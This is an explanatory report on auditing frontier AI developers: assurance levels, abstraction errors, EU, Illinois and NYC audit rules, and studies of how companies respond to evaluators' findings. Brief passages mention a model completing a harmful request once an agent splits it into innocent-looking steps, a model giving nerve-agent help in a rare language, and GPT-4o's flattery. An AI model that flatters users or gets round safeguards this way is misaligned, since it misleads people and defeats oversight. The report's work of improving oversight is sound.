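| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice, undisclosed models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | Careless testing, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment |
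| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

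The invented audit is roughly AAL-2. At that level, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, check that the tested and released models match, and compare written policy with what staff describe. An AAL-1 auditor would largely have accepted the company's account of its testing and probably never have heard of the run with the larger budget.

An assurance level describes how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. So a company that advertises "an AAL-1 audit" tells customers little until they know what the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues also concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

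The largest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they are better at finding mistakes than fraud. If the invented company had deleted the longer run and told its engineers to keep quiet, the auditor would probably have missed it. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision, and the company must account for its computing power, so a large hidden training run would leave a gap in the accounts. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the worst, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an AI safety agreement.

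The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4. It considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 possible by mid-2026. If significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that would benefit from more demand for audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

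Companies usually pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues accept this at the lower levels if auditors disclose the terms, have other sources of income and wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay. They also call for a body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the American regulator of financial auditors. When a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. If the invented company had forbidden interviews, the auditor should have treated that as evidence against its claim.

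### Abstraction errors

An audit can mislead readers even if all its findings are correct. This can happen when someone examines one part of a company in isolation and treats the result as a judgment on the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four common forms of this error.

An audit of only a developer's most visible model leaves out its many others, including research prototypes, special versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, a flawless audit of ChatGPT would have missed the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

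Another form is configuration drift, in which the company changes the filters, tools or instructions around the model but leaves its weights the same. An auditor may also have tested a copy whose settings never matched those of the live product.

Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but complete it when an agent program splits it into a dozen innocent-looking steps, so an auditor who tests only the model will underestimate the risk. The auditor will overestimate it when good monitoring makes a worrying model fairly safe to use.

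The last form concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its research servers exposed. If thieves copy the weights from those servers, they can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. This is expensive, and no audit can cover everything. A narrower audit can still be useful if the auditors report what they left out. Readers can then rely on a finding that a model scored 59 in a particular configuration, but they can't infer from it that the company manages its risks well.

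### Conclusions that expire

Because models and products change so often, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when any of those conditions fails. For example, an auditor could write that her finding applies to model weights with a particular hash, used with the listed tools and up to the tested token budget. The finding would lapse if the company trained the model further or gave it a better search tool.

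Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Filters and settings can change overnight, so they need automatic monitoring. For example, any conclusion about Claude Fable 5's biology blocks would have been out of date the day Anthropic loosened them.

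It is hard to decide which changes to a product should void an audit's conclusion. If every small update does, a company that updates weekly will almost never have a valid audit. Counting only "material" changes requires someone to judge what is material, and the company will usually know about a change first. Conditions that a program can check, such as a hash or a list of tools, are less open to dispute.

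### Faults in the audit's own measurements

Auditors' software can contain errors as serious as the ones they are looking for. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined one kind of check on whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. The check makes small edits to the benchmark's questions. Some edits, such as relabelling the options or rewording a sentence, should not affect the score. Others reverse the property being tested, which should change the score on most benchmarks.

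Li and colleagues summarise the outcome as a ratio. They divide the average effect of the edits that reverse the property by the average effect of the formatting edits or of the rewording edits, whichever is larger. The divisor is set to at least 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the reversing edits move the score by 0.30, the formatting edits by 0.05 and the rewording edits by 0.10. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.10, or 3, so the score responds mostly to the property, as it should. Now suppose a programming error stops the formatting and rewording edits from reaching the model. Their measured effects are zero, so the ratio becomes 0.30 ÷ 0.01, or 30, and the error makes the benchmark look ten times better.

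Li and colleagues ran into five kinds of failure while auditing their own code:

- **Edits that change nothing.** On two benchmarks, one set of formatting edits never reached the text that the scoring program used. An earlier check had reported almost no such cases, because it looked at a different part of the software.
- **Answers the program cannot read.** For one model, the program could extract an answer from only 44% of the replies to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. It counted the rest as wrong.
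- **Scoring that departs from the benchmark's rules.** The team introduced one such error while repairing another fault, and it reduced some effects to exactly zero.
- **Broken pairing.** Each edited question belongs with its original. A calculation that samples the two separately exaggerates the uncertainty.
- **A measure that does not suit the benchmark.** BBQ tests for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer when the person's group changes. A low ratio could therefore mean that the benchmark is broken or that the model is fair.

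The study is small, covering two models with about 7 billion parameters each and five safety benchmarks, with 200 questions from each benchmark. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of the checks that Li and colleagues propose. None could have, because the researchers had not fully implemented two of the checks, so this result is not evidence against the benchmarks. The study also can't show how common such faults are in other auditors' software, but it does show that they occur in practice and that a reader who sees only the final numbers can't notice them. Someone has to read the individual outputs to find them, which is how the faulty search tool in the invented audit was discovered.

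### Four legal approaches

Lawmakers have been less specific than Brundage and colleagues about how an audit should work. The rules below also differ in whether they call for a test, a published document or an audit.

| Rule | What it requires | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Evaluation of the most advanced models, and under the code a report to regulators before release | Independent evaluators under the code, with two exceptions | Code published July 2025, enforcement of the Act since 2 August 2026 |
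| California SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report with each new model | None required | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published framework, a report with each new model and an annual audit | Independent auditor hired by the developer | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An annual bias audit of automated hiring tools | Independent auditor | In force since July 2023 |

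### The EU code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply, and a company that doesn't sign it has to show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

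CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit of signing the code as a presumption that the company complies. However, the code's text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories, in Appendix 3.5, to having qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing, and must have good information security. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse what the evaluators type in, or what the model answers, without the evaluators' permission. This bars a developer from collecting the secret test questions and training the next model on them.

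A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except by a negligible margin of error or a small gain that adds no material risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

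Under this exception, an inexpensive test determines whether a model needs an expensive outside evaluation, so a saturated benchmark could let a more capable model skip that evaluation. The code calls for a wide safety margin to account for measurement error and missing information. A model can serve as a reference only if it went through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code was published. A model that skipped part of the assessment therefore can't be the next reference, which makes it hard for a company to avoid a full assessment for years by comparing each model with its slightly weaker predecessor.

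The other exception applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the missing evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so companies may have honest reasons to use the exception. But the company itself judges how much uncertainty the lack of outside evaluators adds.

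When no exception applies, outside evaluators test the model, and the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company then sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules. Even then, this process is not an audit in the sense used here, because the code does not require the evaluators to judge the company's claims.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

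The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, who represents AI providers in these matters, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office will have to be selective about what it tests itself, because its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

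### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and the results. The report must also state to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that involved none can say so and still comply.

Illinois used the same template and added the audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and within 15 days in California, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but that it was dropped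 in later negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and restrict note-taking and copying.

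The auditor's report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also explain the method, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

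The audit measures compliance with the Act and with the developer's own framework, not the quality of that framework. If the invented company's framework let the chief executive waive the threshold, an auditor could find that her waiver fully complied with the framework. A developer may also change its framework during the year, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

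The Act also does not require the auditor to run a test. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the methods for auditing AI developers are still being developed. One auditor might read the minutes of the release committee, see that it considered a score of 52, and report that the company followed its procedure. Another might carry out every step in the invented example and find that the score should have been 59. Both could plausibly satisfy the Act, although their conclusions deserve very different degrees of trust. Requiring a set level of assurance would remove this difference.

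The Act does cover the company's original announcement. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about how they follow their frameworks. The Act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The invented company could probably use this exception to excuse the faulty search tool, but it would have more trouble if a manager had known about the higher-scoring run and kept it from the committee.

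Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is about the same as the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer that skipped its audit might lose little money the first time, though it would also face bad publicity and possibly higher fines later. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million.

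The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document their safety procedures to making them show that the procedures work. It is the only law of its kind so far, but DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license private organisations to audit the largest developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. If a federal law with equally strict audit and reporting rules passes, Illinois can accept compliance with that law in place of its own requirements.

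### New York City: one ratio as the whole audit

New York City's Local Law 144 has for several years required a much simpler audit of software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. According to *Pramana* (2026), the audit compares selection rates between groups, and employers must give candidates ten business days' notice.

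The comparison uses an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and the tool selects 30 women and 50 men. The women's impact ratio is 30% ÷ 50%, or 0.6. The men's is 1 because their rate is the highest. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Anyone can calculate this statistic and use it to compare two tools, but it leaves out a great deal, including the uncertainty due to sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.6 runs from about 0.42 to 0.86. With ten in each group, selecting three women and five men gives the same ratio, but the interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.9, which is too wide to show whether the tool favours either group.

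A good ratio doesn't mean that the tool works. Software that picked candidates at random would score close to 1 but would be useless to the employer. An employer can also raise the ratio without helping the disadvantaged group. If the tool keeps selecting 30% of the women but lowers its selection rate for men to 37.5%, the ratio rises to 0.8 even though no more women get interviews.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, however, and a candidate could use the figure in a lawsuit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*,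 list the impact ratio and the reliability of the data among the problems that lawmakers elsewhere should address. They work for Eticas.ai, whose software helps employers comply with the law, so they know the audits well but also have a commercial interest in them.

The law's largest weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out this discretion and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

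In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked compliance more systematically by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also not have used such a tool, or have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools in the city may really produce such even results, but an employer with a bad ratio also has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply and publish no audit.

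The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, did little better. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 such cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The review, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

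The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The agency had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the announcement republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had little reason to complain. To find these employers, inspectors would have to ask companies directly what software they use.

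## What studies show about practice and its effects

AI developers often don't disclose what they do with outsiders' test results, so researchers who study this face much the same problem as New York's inspectors. They have counted published findings, scored reports for completeness and interviewed the people who do the work. Their studies describe a lot of testing, little information about the conditions under which it is done, and few fixes that outsiders can confirm.

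### Company responses to 179 findings

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a 2026 paper from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School. Stephen Casper and three co-authors gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings, about 2.5 per report.

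They then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings. A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard according to developers' own safety frameworks. Companies can hardly object to a standard taken from their own policies, but it probably excludes faults that the frameworks don't cover, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

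Of the adverse findings, 179 met further criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance. For each one, they looked for a specific, proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly, with explicit attribution. The researchers found such a response for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86%).

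Suppose an evaluator reports that a model explains how to make a nerve agent when asked in a rare language. The company counts as having responded if it announces that it has extended its filter to that language because of the report. It does not count as having responded if it only thanks its testers and promises to keep improving, because it names no measure, or if it extends the filter without telling anyone.

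That last case is the main objection to the 86%. Companies do make repairs without describing them, as OpenAI did after government testing.

However, silent repairs would have to be very common to change the overall result. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57%, and 77 significant findings would still have had no adequate response. The rate would reach 90% only if companies had silently fixed about 136 of the 154. Retesting can sometimes show whether a company made a silent repair.

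The 86% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. The problem may have remained more often than that, since a documented safeguard may not work. Companies also had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared. One report can contain several findings, so a company that ignored a single long report may account for several of the 154.

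The headline figures combine findings from pre-release tests, where someone at the company was waiting for the result, with findings from independent studies, so they cannot show whether companies act more often on tests that inform a release. The overall response rate of 14% (25 responses to 179 findings) is compatible with very different rates for the two groups. In a hypothetical case where 60 of the findings came from pre-release tests and drew 15 of the responses, the rates would be 25% for pre-release tests and 8% for independent studies. If the responses were spread evenly, both rates would be 14%.

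Even separate rates would need careful reading, because a count of published findings is incomplete. A company may fix a fault before release, after which neither side publishes anything about it. Confidentiality terms like OpenAI's can also keep an unfavourable finding out of the public record, whether or not the company acted on it.

Governments did not make up for the missing company responses. The Belfer Center documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. It also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. The inference from other industries is reasonable, but New York's hiring law shows that a formal duty achieves little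 without enforcement.

### What 20 reports left out

Readers need to know how testers reached a finding to judge whether a company should have acted on it. Staufer and colleagues checked how much of this information was available in 20 reports on leading models, dated from October 2023 to February 2025. Developers wrote 13 of the reports, and outside testers wrote seven.

The researchers scored each report on nine items, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for the limitations of the test (1.30), what the testers examined (1.25) and how they examined it (1.15). Scores were lower for who the testers were (0.75) and what they had assumed (0.56).

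The reports scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on process integrity (0.15), which covers how the testers were selected and paid. No report scored a 2 on either item. Seven gave some information about access, computing power or time. Three gave some about integrity, but they mostly described arrangements with people hired to provide human comparison scores, not with the testers. No report stated when its findings would expire.

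Outside testers' seven reports scored only slightly higher than developers' 13, averaging just under 1.0 compared with 0.8, and all seven scored 0 on integrity. Readers could see that a separate organisation had done the work, but not how it had been chosen or what it had agreed to. Even a more open report can leave gaps. For example, Charnock and colleagues note unmarked omissions in METR's 2026 risk report.

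Reporting also varied within a single company. Google DeepMind's four documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44, the highest score in the survey. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model and an early Mistral report shared the lowest score, 0.22.

These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report would earn full marks for the item on independent review if it stated that there had been none and explained why. The three-point scale is also coarse, and 20 reports are a small sample.

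The omissions are less surprising given what governments and companies ask for. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the process. Only two required or recommended it for access and resources, and none of the six company policies did.

The researchers also interviewed ten experts, who said that people judge evaluators largely by reputation, based on informal impressions of their earlier work. The experts said some reports omit how evaluators were selected and trained because their authors are short of time or think the technical details are enough to show quality. Most readers are other evaluators, since policymakers rarely have the time or technical background to study a report closely.

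### Reporting since early 2025

Later surveys give little sign of general improvement, although they measure different things and so cannot show whether the 0.86 has risen. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from after release. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Their scale ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

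Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for published studies of each subject, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. A developer's report covers many subjects and scores 0 on each one it skips.

The decline in developers' reporting is harder to explain away. The average score was 1.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022, though that covers only four models. It was 0.28 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.66 for the 11 released in the following quarter. Reporting on environmental impact fell the most, from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release.

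Developers used to publish this information, so a lack of methods can't be the only reason for the decline. One of the ten developers' representatives Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another thought companies avoided environmental figures because they didn't want to look bad. Neither the scores nor the interviews cover dangerous capabilities. The researchers left out joint tests with organisations such as METR and UK AISI because those tests deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

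*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards for leading models to the organisations that ran them, and found that the developers ran 68% of them. It also reports that the same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and that developers fund some of the evaluators they use. There may be more such ties, because the paper can include only what evaluators and funders disclose.

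In China, published results are rarer still. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The companies may have tested these models privately, and the total probably includes many minor variants.

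Some organisations have become more open. OpenAI's published contract excerpts and METR's list of redacted evidence cover matters that nearly every report in the 2025 survey left out. Researchers are also still working on better formats. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an aid to interpreting results, based on interviews with 12 technical and policy specialists, including people who run evaluations for governments.

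### Audits that resemble evaluations

Complete reporting would not by itself turn an evaluation into an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) examined how far research on system integration audits meets the standards other industries set for audits. "Integration" here refers to how the parts of a system work together, not to a test that informs a decision. For example, a hospital might use one model to summarise patients' records and another to predict their risk from the summaries. Each model could pass its own tests even if the first omitted a detail the second needed.

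The researchers searched six databases in November 2024 and screened 4,259 documents, of which 58 met their criteria. They compared these with aviation, where audits of this kind have existed since the 1960s. Aviation requires an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system when the fault may lie in the whole system. The 58 documents met the last condition largely because the researchers had selected them for covering more than the model.

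Davis and colleagues conclude that the AI audits they reviewed are closer to evaluations than to formal audits. Nearly 75% of the documents described an internal approach, and fewer than half used the word "auditor". About two-thirds divided the work among several groups, such as developers, medical experts and users, often without making clear who was responsible for the conclusion. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The documents contained more than 28 different approaches for assessing 33 qualities, so two audits of the same system might have little in common.

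Some studies did not measure the system they claimed to audit. Davis and colleagues cite a study of melanoma-detection software that measured only properties of the model, such as sensitivity, the share of real cancers it catches. A hospital would also need to know whether the right image reaches the model and whether a doctor sees the warning in time.

Limited access may explain why so many of the audits were internal. Only a quarter of the documents discussed a role for outside suppliers, though a supplier often holds the data or model an auditor needs. When only the developers have access, they end up checking their own work. According to the review, regulators of medical devices have full access to the systems they audit, so protecting trade secrets does not rule out outside auditors.

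These percentages describe research papers better than practice. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and a proposal without an outside auditor doesn't show that a company refused to admit one. Fewer than 30% concerned general-purpose, generative or similar models. The search also predates METR's work inside Anthropic and the passage of Illinois's audit law, and academic databases may miss audits by companies and community groups. The review is stronger evidence that researchers use the word "audit" loosely than that companies lack independent auditors today.

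### What auditors do besides testing

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of auditors' daily work, though it is a few years old. The researchers started with the software and documents auditors use, collecting 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023. They also interviewed 35 people who carried out audits or built audit tools at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. They divided the work into seven stages. The counts below add up to more than 390, apparently because some tools serve several stages.

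| Stage | What auditors do | Tools | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | Find out where AI is in use and whom it may hurt | 43 | Ways to find and work with the people affected |
| Setting standards | Decide what to measure the system against | 184 | Standards specific enough to apply and broader than fairness |
| Using official access | Examine data or models through channels the company provides | 12 | Access that the company cannot narrow or withdraw |
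| Collecting data | Gather evidence independently, for example from public web pages or volunteers | 42 | Reliable collection software and help with cleaning data |
| Analysing performance | Measure and explain the system's behaviour | 116 | Well-tested methods for more than fairness and explanations |
| Communicating results | Explain the findings to a wider audience | 2 | A public register of audit reports |
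| Seeking change | Campaign or take legal action over the findings | 13 | Places where different professions can work together |

Auditors spend much of their time collecting and preparing data rather than analyzing performance, which includes testing in the usual sense. A government auditor estimated that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are" and which of them can sensibly be joined. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed to help auditors manage or clean such data. A journalist described building software to collect data from websites and then constantly repairing it as the sites changed.

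The 184 tools for setting standards are less useful than their number suggests. Seventy-five were statements of principle, and 41 were checklists or similar aids to self-assessment. Only 8% included any code or data. One auditor at a non-profit worried that lawmakers were adopting the word "audit" without settling what auditors should check.

Collecting evidence without a company's permission can also be risky. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using data from volunteers to study its advertising. Several interviewees feared liability under a US computer crime law if they broke a website's terms of service. One journalist had spent so much time with lawyers that an exemption from this law seemed more valuable to them than official access, which companies had a history of making useless.

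Interviewees rarely mentioned tools for the last two stages, but they worried about what would follow an audit. One said "it should be as important to design the consequences and penalties" as the audit itself. An earlier survey of auditors, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, found that more than 65% saw an unmet need for audited organisations to commit to fixing problems within a set time. The Belfer Center's figures suggest this need remains.

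The tool counts are rough evidence of neglect. Auditors can explain results with a word processor and a press release, so having only two specialised tools doesn't show that few auditors try to explain their results. The sample was also mainly English-language tools and practitioners whom the researchers knew or reached through contacts. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), a later review, reports a similar lack of robust tools, common standards and legal protection for independent auditors. But it draws partly on the same 35 interviews, so it adds less support than a separate study would.

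### When a finding does not lead to a repair

More recent interviews suggest that some teams fail to act on results because they can't tell what to change. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. Most built products on other companies' models, for purposes such as recording medical consultations or answering employees' questions. Their evaluations ranged from "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression, to more systematic testing.

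The gap in the title is the difference between having results and knowing what to do with them. For example, a shop's AI assistant might tell customers that they have 60 days to return a purchase when the limit is 30. The search tool may have retrieved an old policy, the standing instructions may have been unclear, or the model may have misread the right document. A test that only marks the answer wrong doesn't show which of these happened. If the team supplies the correct document by hand and the assistant then answers correctly, the search tool is probably the cause. But the same question can produce different answers on different runs, so the team would need to repeat this check more than once. Fixing one part can also cause new errors elsewhere.

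Large companies have related problems. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual work. Only 36.3% had proper mechanisms for evaluation, and 46.5% chose their measures case by case. Before the current generation of language models, Zhou and colleagues found that 77% of survey respondents evaluated systems mainly to report results in academic papers, not to guide decisions about deployment. Their sample was mostly academic, which accounts for much of that figure.

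Some of the responses missing from the Belfer Center's count might be missing because developers had difficulty finding the cause of a dangerous behaviour. That is a weaker excuse for a leading developer than for a small firm, because the leading developer controls the model, its training and its filters. Even if it can't find the cause, it can restrict access, which would have counted as a response in the study.

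All these accounts are based on what people say about their work. Researchers rely on interviews because companies seldom let them observe the work directly. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) gives this as a reason for interviewing 22 practitioners, some of them students. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) comes closer to observation, because four practitioners from online commerce worked through actual audit records and discussed what they would still need to resolve before acting on them. A sample of four can show which questions arise, but not how often a missing answer prevents a repair.

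Poor reporting and weak follow-up may well be connected. Engineers may be unable to reproduce a poorly documented finding, and a manager who wants to dismiss it can point to the omissions. None of these studies tests that explanation. Researchers could make a first attempt with the Belfer Center's list by scoring the underlying reports as Staufer and colleagues did, then comparing the 25 findings that drew a response with the 154 that did not. They would have to control for severity, because evaluators may document their most alarming findings most carefully, and companies may respond to those however well they are documented.
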